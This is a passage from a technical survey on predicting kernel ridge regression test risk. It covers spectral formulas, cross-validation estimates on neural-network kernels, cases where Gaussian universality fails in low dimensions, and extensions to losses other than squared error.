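Wei and colleagues tested generalized cross-validation on much more realistic kernels than the earlier papers had. They computed the kernels from image classifiers called residual networks (ResNets), with 18 to 101 layers. The kernel's value for two images is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those images, taken with respect to all the network's parameters. Some of the networks had random parameters, and others had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

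These kernels perform well enough to be of practical interest. On CIFAR-10, KRR with the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18 misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the whole network and 14.0% for linear regression on its last layer. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, the corresponding error rates were 19.0%, 15.9% and 33.9%.

Across five datasets and many sample sizes and ridges, over 90% of the test risk estimates had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. The correlation between estimated and measured risk was at least 0.979 on every dataset. The estimates were nearly perfect for large ridges and less accurate for small ones. They were still good at the best ridge and where the test risk was much larger than the training risk, so the agreement was not trivial.

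Two other estimates did much worse. One used only the eigenvalues and assumed the target has no preferred direction, with its signal strength and noise level fitted to the measured risks. Its correlation with the risk was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The other used the norm of the fitted function, as many classical error bounds do, and was negatively correlated with the risk on every dataset.

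Wei and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges to the true risk when a precise version of the random matrix approximation holds. Their error bound is proportional to 1/√n divided by the ridge per sample, so it gives little information near zero ridge. Like the conditions in the later theorems, their assumption involves the unknown distribution, so it cannot be checked directly. They could only use measurable quantities to check that its two parts were consistent with each other.

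One of their experiments does test a prediction from the spectrum, but only for the rate at which the risk falls. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like i^(−a) and the squared target coefficients v_i² fall like i^(−b). Without noise and with the best ridge, KRR learns roughly the first n modes, so the remaining risk is about the sum of v_i² over i > n, which falls like n^(−(b−1)). Cui and co-authors had derived this rate from the spectral risk formula in 2021.

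Wei and colleagues estimated the exponents without using the distorted pool eigenvalues. At zero ridge, 1/κ is close to the trace of K_n⁻¹ and grows like n^a, so a is the slope of this trace plotted against n on logarithmic axes. A similar relation, with yᵀ(K_n + δI)⁻¹y in place of the trace, gives b. The table compares the predicted and measured rates.

| Data and network | Eigenvalue exponent a | Predicted rate b − 1 | Measured rate |
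|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 1.66 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained ResNet-18 | 1.35 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, random ResNet-18 | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, random ResNet-34 | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 1.20 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

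The predicted rates are within about 20% of the measured ones and mostly a little too high. The table also shows why pretraining helps. Pretrained networks' eigenvalues decay more slowly, which by itself would make learning harder, but the target's weight moves so far towards the leading eigenfunctions that the risk falls faster. The rate is a coarse test, however, because any theory in which KRR learns roughly the first n modes would give the same exponent. The comparison also does not test the constant in front, where the overfitting coefficient enters.

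The exponents also show which theorems could apply to such data. A target belongs to the kernel's function space only if b is greater than a + 1. For the random network on Fashion-MNIST, b would have to exceed 2.66, but its estimated value is about 1.2. The targets in the other rows of the table also miss the condition by a wide margin. Cheng and Montanari's theorem on the bias does not cover such targets, but Misiakiewicz and Saeed's does if the features satisfy its conditions.

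### Predicting learning curves from the data covariance

Karkada and colleagues avoided diagonalizing a large kernel matrix, the most computationally demanding step of the usual test. Their method predicts the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a polynomial expansion of the target, then uses the spectral risk formula to compute a learning curve.

The method applies to kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. Let γ_1, …, γ_d be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let z_i be the i-th principal coordinate divided by √γ_i. On a sphere, such a kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, so it has an expansion

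K(x,x') = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) ⟨x,x'⟩^ℓ.

Karkada and colleagues use a sphere whose squared radius r² is the average squared length of an input, which equals the sum of the γ_i. On this sphere, the Gaussian kernel of width s has c_ℓ = exp(−r²/s²)/s^(2ℓ).

Their Hermite eigenstructure ansatz gives one eigenfunction for each list α = (α_1, …, α_d) of non-negative integers:

λ_α = c_|α| · Π γ_i^(α_i), φ_α(x) = Π h_(α_i)(z_i).

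Here |α| is the sum of the α_i, and h_k is the normalized Hermite polynomial of degree k. The eigenvalues agree with the bounds that Wortsman and Loureiro proved at about the same time for Gaussian inputs. The eigenfunctions do not depend on the kernel, which only sets the c_ℓ.

The ansatz predicts the order in which KRR learns different functions. Suppose that the inputs have total variance 1, that the first principal direction has variance 0.3, and that the kernel is Gaussian with width 4. Relative to the eigenvalue of the constant function, the first coordinate has eigenvalue 0.3/16 ≈ 0.019 and its square has 0.09/256 ≈ 0.00035. A coordinate with variance 0.0056 has the same eigenvalue as that square, so KRR learns the square of the first coordinate before it learns a linear function of any coordinate with variance below 0.0056.

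For Gaussian inputs, Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for the Gaussian kernel as its width grows, and for kernels that depend only on the inner product as the ratios c_(ℓ+1)/c_ℓ go to zero. For real data, they treat the ansatz as a claim that may be more or less accurate in a given case, and identify three conditions for it to hold.

- **The coefficients must decay quickly.** Each c_ℓ must be much larger than γ_1c_(ℓ+1), which for the Gaussian kernel means that s² is much larger than γ_1. In synthetic Gaussian data with γ_1 ≈ 0.83, the ansatz broke down once the width fell to about 1.
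- **For some kernels, the data must have many effective dimensions.** The ansatz uses the kernel's values only on a sphere, so the inputs must have nearly equal lengths. The relevant number is (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², and about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel. The Gaussian kernel does not need this condition because it is smooth where its two inputs coincide.
- **The data must be "Gaussian enough".** Karkada and colleagues leave this phrase without a precise definition and judge it by the histograms of the first few principal coordinates.

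The second condition is more restrictive than it sounds. CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10, has only about 9 effective dimensions, although each image has 3,072 pixel values. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues therefore partly equalized the variances and rescaled every image to the same length. In their Laplace-kernel experiment with real labels, the prediction failed without the rescaling.

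The third condition causes trouble in expanding the target. If the inputs were exactly Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials would be orthogonal, and averaging the label times each polynomial would give its coefficient. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so this method counts some of the target's weight twice. Karkada and colleagues first orthogonalize the polynomials on the sample one at a time, starting with the lowest degrees, using 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 polynomials. This takes about as long as diagonalizing a kernel matrix of the same size, but the same expansion works for every kernel and ridge. They add the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the 30,000th to the ridge, as the theory of the tail suggests.

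They compared the predictions with KRR on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used a ridge of 0.001 and averaged over up to 50 training sets. Some targets were single Hermite polynomials or random combinations of them, and others came from the real labels, such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd house numbers. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones for several kernels. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the method also predicted how many samples KRR needs to reduce the risk to 0.5, including the constant factor that theories of learning rates don't determine. They again show the agreement in plots and give no table of errors.

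In one comparison, Karkada and colleagues also made the prediction the older way, by diagonalizing a 25,000 × 25,000 kernel matrix. That prediction became less accurate as the number of training samples approached 25,000, as one would expect without the correction for training points in the pool. The prediction from the covariance did not have this problem. A third prediction, which treated the images as Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, was far off, so the unequal variances are essential to the result.

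### One Gaussian assumption fails where the other holds

Karkada and colleagues list six approximations. Two are Gaussian inputs and Gaussian universality, and the others include replacing the kernel with its values on a sphere and assuming a sample large enough for the formula to be accurate. An error in the predicted learning curve would not show which of the six had failed.

For this reason they also tested the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions separately, without training KRR on any target. They took 8,000 samples from each of four datasets and used a Gaussian kernel of width 3. The predictions agreed well with the measurements on CIFAR-10, less well on SVHN and worse again on MNIST. On the UCI Mushroom dataset, a table of mushroom characteristics, the measurements roughly followed the predicted trend, but the predicted values were wrong. The histograms of the first principal coordinates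 became less Gaussian in the same order. The ansatz thus works better on more complicated data, probably because each principal coordinate of a complicated image is a sum of many weakly related contributions.

The two Gaussian assumptions can be tested separately on MNIST. The Hermite ansatz describes MNIST's eigenfunctions poorly, so the assumption about the inputs fails. But Canatar and colleagues and Simon and colleagues accurately predicted KRR's test risk on MNIST from eigenvalues and coefficients measured on a pool of samples. The formula therefore does not need Gaussian inputs if it is given the right spectrum. When a prediction from the covariance fails on a simple dataset, the first step is to compare the spectrum it used with the one obtained by diagonalizing a kernel matrix on a few thousand samples.

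Karkada and colleagues consider Gaussian universality of the eigenfunctions well established by the earlier work. This claim is somewhat stronger than the experiments support. None of them included KRR on a Gaussian surrogate, so they did not test universality on its own. They also cover a narrow range of data, since nearly all of the inputs are images and the Higgs experiment tested only the estimator based on training data. Other kinds of data can behave differently, such as the stock returns described earlier, which have power-law tails.

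## Low-dimensional inputs, where the prediction breaks

With one-dimensional inputs, the spectral risk formula can be wrong by a fixed percentage no matter how large the sample is. One case is simple enough to work out exactly.

### Interpolating noise on an interval

Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1], let the kernel be the Laplace kernel exp(−|x−x'|/s), and suppose that the labels are pure noise with variance σ². The best possible prediction is zero everywhere, with a test risk of σ². Ridgeless regression instead passes through every label. Between two neighbouring training points, the fitted function depends only on their two labels, and once the gap between them is much shorter than s, it is a straight line. At a fraction u of the way across the gap, the fitted value is

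f̂(x) = (1 − u) y_left + u y_right,

and its variance is ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². The variance is σ² at the training points and σ²/2 midway between them, with an average of 2σ²/3. This average does not depend on the length of the gap, so the risk is the same wherever the training points lie:

(1 + 2/3)σ² ≈ 1.67σ².

The stretches beyond the outermost training points cover only about 2/n of the interval, so they hardly matter.

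The formula's prediction requires the eigenvalues. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, showed that in one dimension the eigenfunctions of the Laplace kernel solve

φ'' = (1/s² − 2p(x)/(λs)) φ,

where p is the density of the inputs. For a uniform density the solutions are sines and cosines with frequencies close to πi, which gives λ_i ≈ 2/(π²s i²). For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α), the overfitting coefficient E_0 tends to α, so the predicted risk is 2σ². This is 20% too high. If we count only the risk that comes from fitting noise, it is 50% too high.

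Other papers also find that the noise adds a fixed amount of risk. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for straight-line interpolation, and *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) shows it for ridgeless regression with the Laplace kernel. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) proves that the excess risk does not vanish in any fixed odd dimension. The formula therefore predicts the correct qualitative behaviour here but the wrong constant.

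### The cause of the error

The formula treats the leave-one-out quantities q_j as a single constant, which amounts to assuming that the error bars of Gaussian process regression have the same width at every input. At zero ridge, the square of the error bar at x is

w(x) = K(x,x) − k(x)ᵀK_n⁻¹k(x).

It is zero at a training point and grows with distance from the nearest ones. For the Laplace kernel, it is approximately 2h·u(1 − u)/s at a fraction u of the way across a gap of length h.

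How much w(x) varies depends on how the training points are arranged. If they are evenly spaced, only u varies. The average of u(1 − u) is 1/6 and the average of its square is 1/30, so the variance of w(x) divided by its squared mean is 36/30 − 1 = 0.2. If the points are random, the gaps vary too, and a fresh input is more likely to land in a wide one. The gap it lands in has mean length 2/n and mean squared length 6/n², which raises the relative variance to 1.5 · 1.2 − 1 = 0.8.

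Neither number shrinks as n grows. For Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues, the relative variance is about 2/n, so the constant is a good approximation and the risk approaches 2σ². The discrepancy in the example is therefore a failure of Gaussian universality. The formula is correct for the Gaussian surrogate, but the real features have a different risk.

The average of w(x) is exactly the expected test risk of ridgeless regression when the labels have no noise and the target is drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel. The formula predicts that this risk is nκ, which is 1/(2sn) here. The table compares this prediction, and the one for noise, with the true values for large n.

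| | Evenly spaced points | Random points | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from fitting label noise, divided by σ² | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Risk for a random target without noise, times sn | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

With random points, the formula overestimates the error from label noise and underestimates the error on a noiseless target by 25%. When both effects are present, they partly cancel, so an experiment could agree well with the formula at some sample sizes by accident. The second row also shows that the eigenvalues and target coefficients do not determine the risk in this setting, since all three columns have the same spectrum but different values.

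Label noise is also affected because the two rows are directly linked. With a ridge δ, the matrix K_n⁻¹ in w(x) becomes (K_n + δI)⁻¹, and the derivative of w(x) with respect to δ is the squared length of (K_n + δI)⁻¹k(x). Multiplied by σ², this is the variance that label noise adds to the prediction at x. For any features, the risk from fitting noise is therefore σ² times the rate at which the average of w(x) grows with the ridge. That rate is 2/3 for straight-line interpolation at zero ridge, while the formula, which holds w(x) constant across inputs, gives 1.

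This problem appears in the diagonal of the inverse kernel matrix. A training point with gaps a and b to its two neighbours has a diagonal entry of about (s/2)(1/a + 1/b) in K_n⁻¹. With random points, these entries vary enormously because some pairs lie very close together. Those pairs also make generalized cross-validation fail. On pure noise at zero ridge, its risk estimate grows roughly like n/(log n)², while the true risk stays at 1.67σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation remains correct on average.

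### Few data between two classes

In the example above, the formula predicts the wrong constant. Tomasini and colleagues found a noiseless problem in which it also predicts the wrong learning rate. Their inputs are one-dimensional with density proportional to |x|^χ exp(−x²), and the label is the sign of x. There are plenty of data near the class boundary at x = 0 when χ = 0, but the density vanishes there when χ > 0. This imitates the sparse regions that separate classes in two-dimensional pictures of datasets such as MNIST.

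In ridgeless regression with a wide Laplace kernel, the fitted function equals 1 between neighbouring training points to the right of the boundary, where every label is 1, and −1 between those to the left. Errors occur only in the gap that contains the boundary, where the function rises from −1 to 1 in a straight line. This gap has an average probability of order 1/n, so the risk is also of order 1/n. This holds for every χ, because a density that vanishes at the boundary makes the gap wider but not more probable.

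For the formula, Tomasini and colleagues solved the differential equation for the eigenfunctions approximately, using a method from quantum mechanics. They found eigenvalues proportional to i^(−2) and a predicted risk that falls as

n^(−1 − χ/(χ+2)).

With χ = 0 the formula gives the correct exponent but the wrong constant. For uniform inputs on [0,1] and a class boundary in the middle, the true risk is about 4/(3n), while the formula gives 1/n. With χ = 1 the formula predicts a risk proportional to n^(−4/3), so raising n from 100 to 10,000 should cut the risk by a factor of about 460, but the true risk falls by a factor of 100.

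The error depends on only two training points, the nearest one on each side of the boundary. It therefore fluctuates between training sets by an amount comparable to its own size, however large n is. The replica method, one way to derive the formula, assumes that such fluctuations vanish.

The Gaussian assumption fails mainly because all the eigenfunctions grow large at the same inputs. Near x = 0 they oscillate with the same envelope, proportional to |x|^(−χ/4), so they share a scale factor, as the features did in the coin-toss example. Each eigenfunction also takes large values more often than a Gaussian variable does, but its fourth moment is finite, so its tails alone are fairly mild.

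### Recovery in higher dimension

In d dimensions, Tomasini and colleagues kept the first coordinate as before, made the label depend on it alone, and spread the other coordinates evenly over a sphere. They used a scaling argument instead of a proof. At zero ridge, the fitted function is unreliable near the boundary, within about the typical spacing between training points, which is of order n^(−1/(d+χ)). The true risk is then proportional to n^(−(1+χ)/(d+χ)), while the formula gives n^(−(1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ)). The table compares the two exponents for χ = 1.

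| Dimension d | Exponent of the true risk | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

At d = 10 no realistic experiment could distinguish the two exponents. The constants could still differ, but the agreement between the exponents helps to explain why the formula works on photographs. For CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, Tomasini and colleagues used an estimate of 35 for the dimension of the data and χ = 1.5, which give exponents of 0.0685 and 0.0686.

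The fitted function was less predictable than its average risk. Tomasini and colleagues trained pairs of predictors on different CIFAR-10 samples and compared them on the images they assigned to opposite classes. With almost no ridge, the difference between the two predictions only halved when the sample grew a hundredfold. The formula can therefore predict the average risk well even when its underlying assumption fails near the class boundary.

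### Why a larger ridge restores agreement

In the same experiments, the formula worked once the ridge exceeded a threshold. A ridge smooths the fitted function over some length ℓ. When ℓ is much larger than the spacing between training points, each prediction averages over many of them, and the exact position of any one point matters little.

For the Laplace kernel on uniform inputs, the fit with a ridge is approximately a weighted average of the labels, with weights proportional to exp(−|x − x_j|/ℓ) and

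ℓ = √(δs/(2n)).

About m = 2nℓ = √(2nsδ) training points lie within ℓ of x. The actual count varies from place to place by about √m, so its relative variation falls like 1/√m. When m is large, the squared error bar w(x) therefore has nearly the same value at every input, as the formula assumes.

The change happens when m is around 1, so the threshold ridge is of order 1/n. In the model with a sparse boundary, ℓ scales as (δs/n)^(1/(2+χ)) near x = 0, and the nearest training point is at a distance of order n^(−1/(1+χ)). Setting the two equal gives a threshold of n^(−1/(1+χ)), and in d dimensions Tomasini and colleagues obtained

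δ* ~ n^(−1/(d+χ)).

They checked this by plotting the measured risk against δ/δ* for several sample sizes. The curves coincided and began to deviate from the prediction at the same value of δ/δ*. The estimator that Jacot and colleagues compute from the training set also failed at that value.

For evenly spaced points, the transition is easy to see because the risk from fitting label noise has a closed form, σ²(2 + 3g)/(3(1 + 2g)^(3/2)), where g = nsδ. The table compares this with the formula's value, σ²(E − 1).

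| g = nsδ | Training points within ℓ | Exact noise risk / σ² | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.583 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1108 | 0.1111 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.0353 | 0.0353 |

A ridge that averages over one or two points already reduces the error to 4%. Random points should need a somewhat larger ridge, because the number of points within ℓ varies from place to place.

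The threshold falls as n grows, so any fixed ridge is eventually large enough. But in high dimension the threshold falls very slowly. With d = 35 and χ = 1.5, a hundred times more data lowers it by only 12%. Image experiments with a tiny ridge may therefore stay below the threshold at every practical sample size. In that case the formula works because the dimension is high, not because of the ridge.

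### Swapping real features for Gaussian ones

A few experiments test universality on its own, by running KRR a second time on Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues.

*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* did this for the kernel min(x, x') on [0,1], whose eigenfunctions are sine waves and whose ridgeless fit is again straight-line interpolation. The experiment compared the sine features with 2,000 independent features, either Gaussian or random signs, for sample sizes from 100 to 1,000, and varied the eigenvalue decay, the target and the ridge. The learning curves for all three kinds of features coincided on the plots. For example, where the variance was predicted to fall as n^(−1) and n^(−0.5), the measured exponents were −1.00 and −0.51.

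The ridges in these experiments were never far below the level at which the formula starts to fail. The plots also use logarithmic axes, which make a constant error of 25% hard to see. They are good evidence that the predicted and measured learning rates agree, but weaker evidence that the risks do.

The paper's theorems have the same scope. They compare upper bounds on the rate at which the risk falls for independent features and for a broad class of dependent ones. For the dependent class, the sum of squares of the first k eigenfunctions must be at most a constant times k at every input, and the combined weight of the remaining eigenfunctions must stay within constant factors of its mean. These conditions allow w(x) to vary by a constant factor, so they can control the risk only up to a constant factor.

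The bounds agree when δ is at least of order nλ_n, which the paper calls a strong ridge. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α), the threshold is n^(−(α−1)). The Laplace kernel in d dimensions has α = 1 + 1/d, so this becomes n^(−1/d), the threshold Tomasini and colleagues found for χ = 0 by a different argument. Even with a strong ridge, the paper leaves open whether its variance bound for dependent features is tight.

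With a weaker ridge, the variance for independent features settles at a constant multiple of σ², while the bound for dependent features grows like n^(2(α−1)). In two experiments with inputs spread uniformly over a disk, the variance leveled off in one and grew in the other. With the Laplace kernel, the variance of ridgeless regression stayed between 0.40 and 0.45 as n rose to 1,000. The formula would give 0.5 if the noise had unit variance, because α = 1.5 here. With the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer, the variance rose into the thousands. The paper describes that kernel's eigenvalues as falling like a power of i, so the formula would have predicted a constant.

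Pairs of nearby training points are probably the cause. If two points at distance a from each other have different noisy labels, the fitted function must have a slope of about σ/a between them. With the Laplace kernel, the function can turn sharply at each training point, so the steep piece ends there. With a smoother kernel, the function must continue the slope into the next gap, where it overshoots by about σ/(na).

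Among n random points on an interval, the closest pair is about 1/n² apart. The overshoot there is of order nσ over a length of about 1/n, which adds about nσ² to the risk. For a kernel on the interval whose eigenvalues fall as i^(−4), the formula predicts a noise risk of 3σ² regardless of n. The prediction can therefore be far too low for smooth kernels, whereas it was too high for the Laplace kernel. The neural tangent kernel in the disk experiment is smooth at every pair of points inside the disk, so the same overshoot probably occurs there.

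These comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. The most direct test from 2026 is in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, where Turnbull and Simon trained kernel machines to infer a linear rule from examples. Each input is a list of L example pairs followed by a new point, and the target is the rule's value at that point. The rule has d coefficients and comes from a small set of T training tasks.

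Turnbull and Simon compared three curves for d = 1, L = 8 and T = 4, using a Gaussian kernel: the formula, KRR on the real inputs, and KRR on a Gaussian surrogate with the same second moments. The surrogate's risk followed the formula at every sample size. The risk on the real inputs also matched the formula over most of the range, but was higher near the interpolation peak, where the formula's risk rises sharply. The excess was clearest when the ridge was small. Since the surrogate has the same eigenvalues and target coefficients, the difference must come from the distribution of the eigenfunctions, not from an error in the spectrum or the finite sample.

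The "dimension" d = 1 in this experiment is the number of coefficients in the rule. Each kernel input has 17 numbers, so a long input vector does not guarantee universality. Turnbull and Simon saw no such failure for d > 1, and in their main experiment, with d = 5, the formula matched the measured error for sample sizes up to 50,000. They attribute the failure at d = 1 to the non-Gaussianity of the data but do not analyse it further. Variation in the length of the inputs may contribute. With d = 1, the eight example points contribute only eight independent squares to the squared length, which therefore varies by about 50% of its mean. Many features would then increase and decrease together.

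### Noisy labels and universality

In *Generalization error of spectral algorithms*, Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024) found universality when the labels are noisy but not when they are noiseless. This seems to contradict the opening example, where ridgeless regression on pure noise gave 1.67σ² instead of 2σ².

They compared two models with the same power-law eigenvalues and target coefficients. One has independent Gaussian features, and the other has n evenly spaced inputs on a circle, with a random common shift and a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. They studied a family of methods that multiply the labels' component along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by a factor h between 0 and 1, or sometimes above 1. The family includes KRR, where h = λ/(λ + δ/n), and gradient descent stopped early.

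The circle model has an exact solution because of aliasing. On n evenly spaced points, a wave of frequency k takes the same values as waves of frequency k + n, k + 2n and so on, so all their weight ends up in one mode of the kernel matrix. Gaussian features don't coincide exactly in this way. Velikanov and colleagues used random matrix approximations to derive the corresponding risk for the Gaussian model.

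With noisy labels, both risks approach the same simple expression,

Σ (1 − h_i)² v_i² + (σ²/n) Σ h_i²,

where the sums run over roughly the first n eigenfunctions. (The risk here leaves out the noise in the test label.) The theorem has a condition, however: the eigenfunctions near the n-th must not dominate this expression. Ridgeless regression violates the condition. It has h_i = 1 throughout, so every eigenfunction contributes σ²/n to the noise term, and most of the total comes from those with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the ones that aliasing affects most. Setting h = 1 in the exact solution for the circle, with eigenvalues that fall as i^(−2), gives a noise risk of 2σ²/3, the same as straight-line interpolation.

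For KRR the condition holds when δ shrinks more slowly than n^(−(α−1)), by a factor of at least a small power of n. The theorem therefore covers both the ridge that minimizes the risk on noisy labels and gradient descent stopped at the best time, but not fits that pass through noisy labels. The same boundary separates strong from weak ridges in the other two analyses.

Label noise matters in this result mainly because it makes a substantial ridge worthwhile. When the labels are noiseless, the best ridge is tiny or even negative. Unless the target is very smooth, the remaining risk then comes from eigenfunctions near the n-th, and the two models' risks have the same rate but different constants. In the earlier table, for example, evenly spaced points gave 0.333 and the formula gave 0.5. For smoother targets on the circle, with v_i² falling faster than i^(−2α−1), the remaining risk comes from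 the first few eigenfunctions. The formula can also work on noiseless labels if the ridge is larger than necessary, as in the experiments of Tomasini and colleagues above their threshold.

The agreement that Velikanov and colleagues proved is also a limited test of the formula. Whenever δ is far above n^(−(α−1)), the sum Σ L_i² is much smaller than n, so the overfitting coefficient E is close to 1. Their theorem doesn't cover the cases in which E differs substantially from 1.

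## Losses other than squared error

Most classifiers minimize something other than squared error. With labels y of 1 or −1 and a prediction f, a support vector machine uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf), and logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−yf)). Both can keep KRR's penalty δ‖f‖² and so remain linear methods on the feature vector ψ(x), but neither has a closed-form solution. For Gaussian features, theorists can still compute the limiting test error from a few equations. With these losses, however, replacing the actual features with Gaussian ones, as in KRR, can give wrong predictions of test error even when quadratic forms of the features concentrate.

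### What one training sample adds

Suppose we have fitted a predictor to every training sample except (x, y), and it predicts z₀ at x. Adding the missing sample raises the minimum of the training objective by approximately

min_z { ℓ(z, y) + (z − z₀)²/q },

where ℓ is the loss and q is a quadratic form ψ(x)ᵀAψ(x) whose matrix A depends only on the other samples, as in the derivation for KRR. The second term is the cost of moving the prediction at x from z₀ to z, which makes the other samples fit worse or the penalty grow. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, build their proof on this expression.

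For squared loss, the minimum is (y − z₀)²/(1 + q). If q is nearly constant, averaging this over new samples requires only the mean of (y − z₀)², which depends only on the second moments of the features and the label. For the absolute loss |z − y|, with e = y − z₀, the minimum is e²/q when |e| ≤ q/2 and |e| − q/4 otherwise, so its average depends on the whole distribution of e.

For example, let q = 2 and let e have mean 0 and variance 1. The average is 1/3 under squared loss for any such distribution. Under absolute loss, it is 0.425 if e is Gaussian and 0.5 if e is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

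At test time, too, the average squared error depends only on second moments, while the fraction of misclassified inputs depends on the joint distribution of prediction and label.

The test error can also be found from the minimum of the training objective, by adding s times the test error to the objective for a small number s. The derivative of the minimum with respect to s at s = 0 is the test error of the original fit. Two kinds of features that give the same minimum for every small s therefore have the same test error. Most of the proofs below use this argument.

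### Three claims called universality

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* defines the three kinds of universality mentioned earlier:

- Performance universality means that the test risk, or another measure of performance, tends to the same limit as for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance.
- Score universality means that the prediction at a new input is approximately Gaussian.
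- Minimizer universality means that the fitted weight vector ŵ is approximately Gaussian across training sets.

Minimizer universality is plausible even for strongly non-Gaussian features, because ŵ behaves like an average of contributions from many weakly dependent samples. The paper assumes it and derives the distribution of predictions from it:

⟨ŵ, ψ(x)⟩ ≈ ⟨μ, ψ(x)⟩ + αz.

Here μ is the average of ŵ over training sets, z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x, and α is a constant that measures how much the fit varies between training sets. The prediction is therefore Gaussian exactly when ⟨μ, ψ(x)⟩ is. If the features are independent and equal to 1 or −1, and the weight in μ is spread evenly over hundreds of them, the prediction is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If most of the weight is on a single feature, the prediction can have two peaks.

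These statements concern new inputs. At the training inputs, predictions are generally not Gaussian even when the features are, because the model was fitted to the labels there. Hu and Lu show this for logistic regression with 900 features and 1,800 samples, where the histograms of these predictions become less Gaussian as the ridge shrinks.

### Theorems for general losses

Hu and Lu studied random features, which are the outputs of a network layer with fixed random weights. The input g is a vector of d independent Gaussians, and feature j is σ(⟨f_j, g⟩) for a random vector f_j and a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. As the number of features p grows, these models approach kernel methods. The Gaussian substitute for feature j is

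μ_0 + μ_1⟨f_j, g⟩ + μ_2 z_j,

where z_j is independent Gaussian noise and the constants match the mean, the linear part and the total variance of σ. For the ReLU activation max(t, 0), the substitute is about 0.40 + 0.50⟨f_j, g⟩ + 0.30 z_j. It keeps the linear part of the feature and replaces the curved part with noise.

Hu and Lu proved that the training and test errors have the same limits for both kinds of features when n, p and d grow in proportion. Their proof assumes that the label depends on the input through a single projection, the loss is convex and smooth, the penalty is strongly convex (such as a ridge), and the activation is an odd function with bounded derivatives. For the test error, they also assume that the minimum of the Gaussian objective has a limit that changes smoothly under small perturbations like the one above.

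Their proof replaces the training samples one at a time. Each replacement changes the average objective by at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors, so all n replacements change it by at most about p^(−1/2). At each step, they show that the prediction at the sample being replaced is nearly Gaussian if the weights are fitted without that sample and no single weight is large.

In the 2020 simulations, with d = 200 and n = 600, the two models had nearly equal errors for squared loss with the ReLU activation and for logistic loss with the hyperbolic tangent. But when n is proportional to d, a rotation-invariant kernel method can learn only the linear part of the target, so the theorem does not show what happens when the model learns nonlinear functions.

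Montanari and Saeed (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, allow nonconvex losses and much more general features, again with n and p in proportion. They define a domain of Gaussianity as a set of weight vectors w over which ⟨w, ψ(x)⟩ is uniformly close to Gaussian. If such a set contains all the weights allowed in the fit and the direction that generates the labels, the minimum training error has the same limit as for Gaussian features.

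They also construct an example showing why the condition matters. The features are independent and equal to 1 or −1, so quadratic forms concentrate even better than for Gaussian features. The loss for a prediction t is |1 − |t||, capped at 1, and the weight vector must have length 1. Putting all the weight on one feature gives predictions of 1 and −1, and so zero loss on every sample. With Gaussian features and enough samples per feature, the minimum training loss stays above a positive constant. The loss is artificial, but the example shows that concentration of quadratic forms is not sufficient when the loss is not squared error, because minimizing the loss can select a direction in which the features are not Gaussian.

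For independent features, the condition holds when the largest weight tends to zero. Saeed and Montanari prove that, in some models with more features than samples, a fit with such evenly spread weights exists whenever there is a fit of bounded size. One of their results for the test error also requires a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. Another covers models that can fit the training data perfectly, but it concerns the smallest test error among all nearly perfect fits and doesn't specify which of them a training algorithm would find.

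The 2026 paper on universality breakdown objects that the condition effectively assumes Gaussian predictions, an assumption that can fail when the fitted weights align with structure in the data. One of Saeed and Montanari's theorems covers sample sizes of order d² for the gradient features of a two-layer network, but it requires an activation for which σ(z) is uncorrelated with both z and z² when z is Gaussian. This excludes the quadratic component of the features, which causes the failure described next.

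### Two targets and four combinations of losses

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied whether Gaussian universality holds for random features trained with losses other than squared error. They took both n and p to be of order d², which is enough to learn quadratic functions. Universality is well established at this scale for squared loss.

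Their main experiment used d = 50, n = 1,250, a small ridge and the ReLU activation. It compared two targets. One depends on the input only through its projection t on a single direction:

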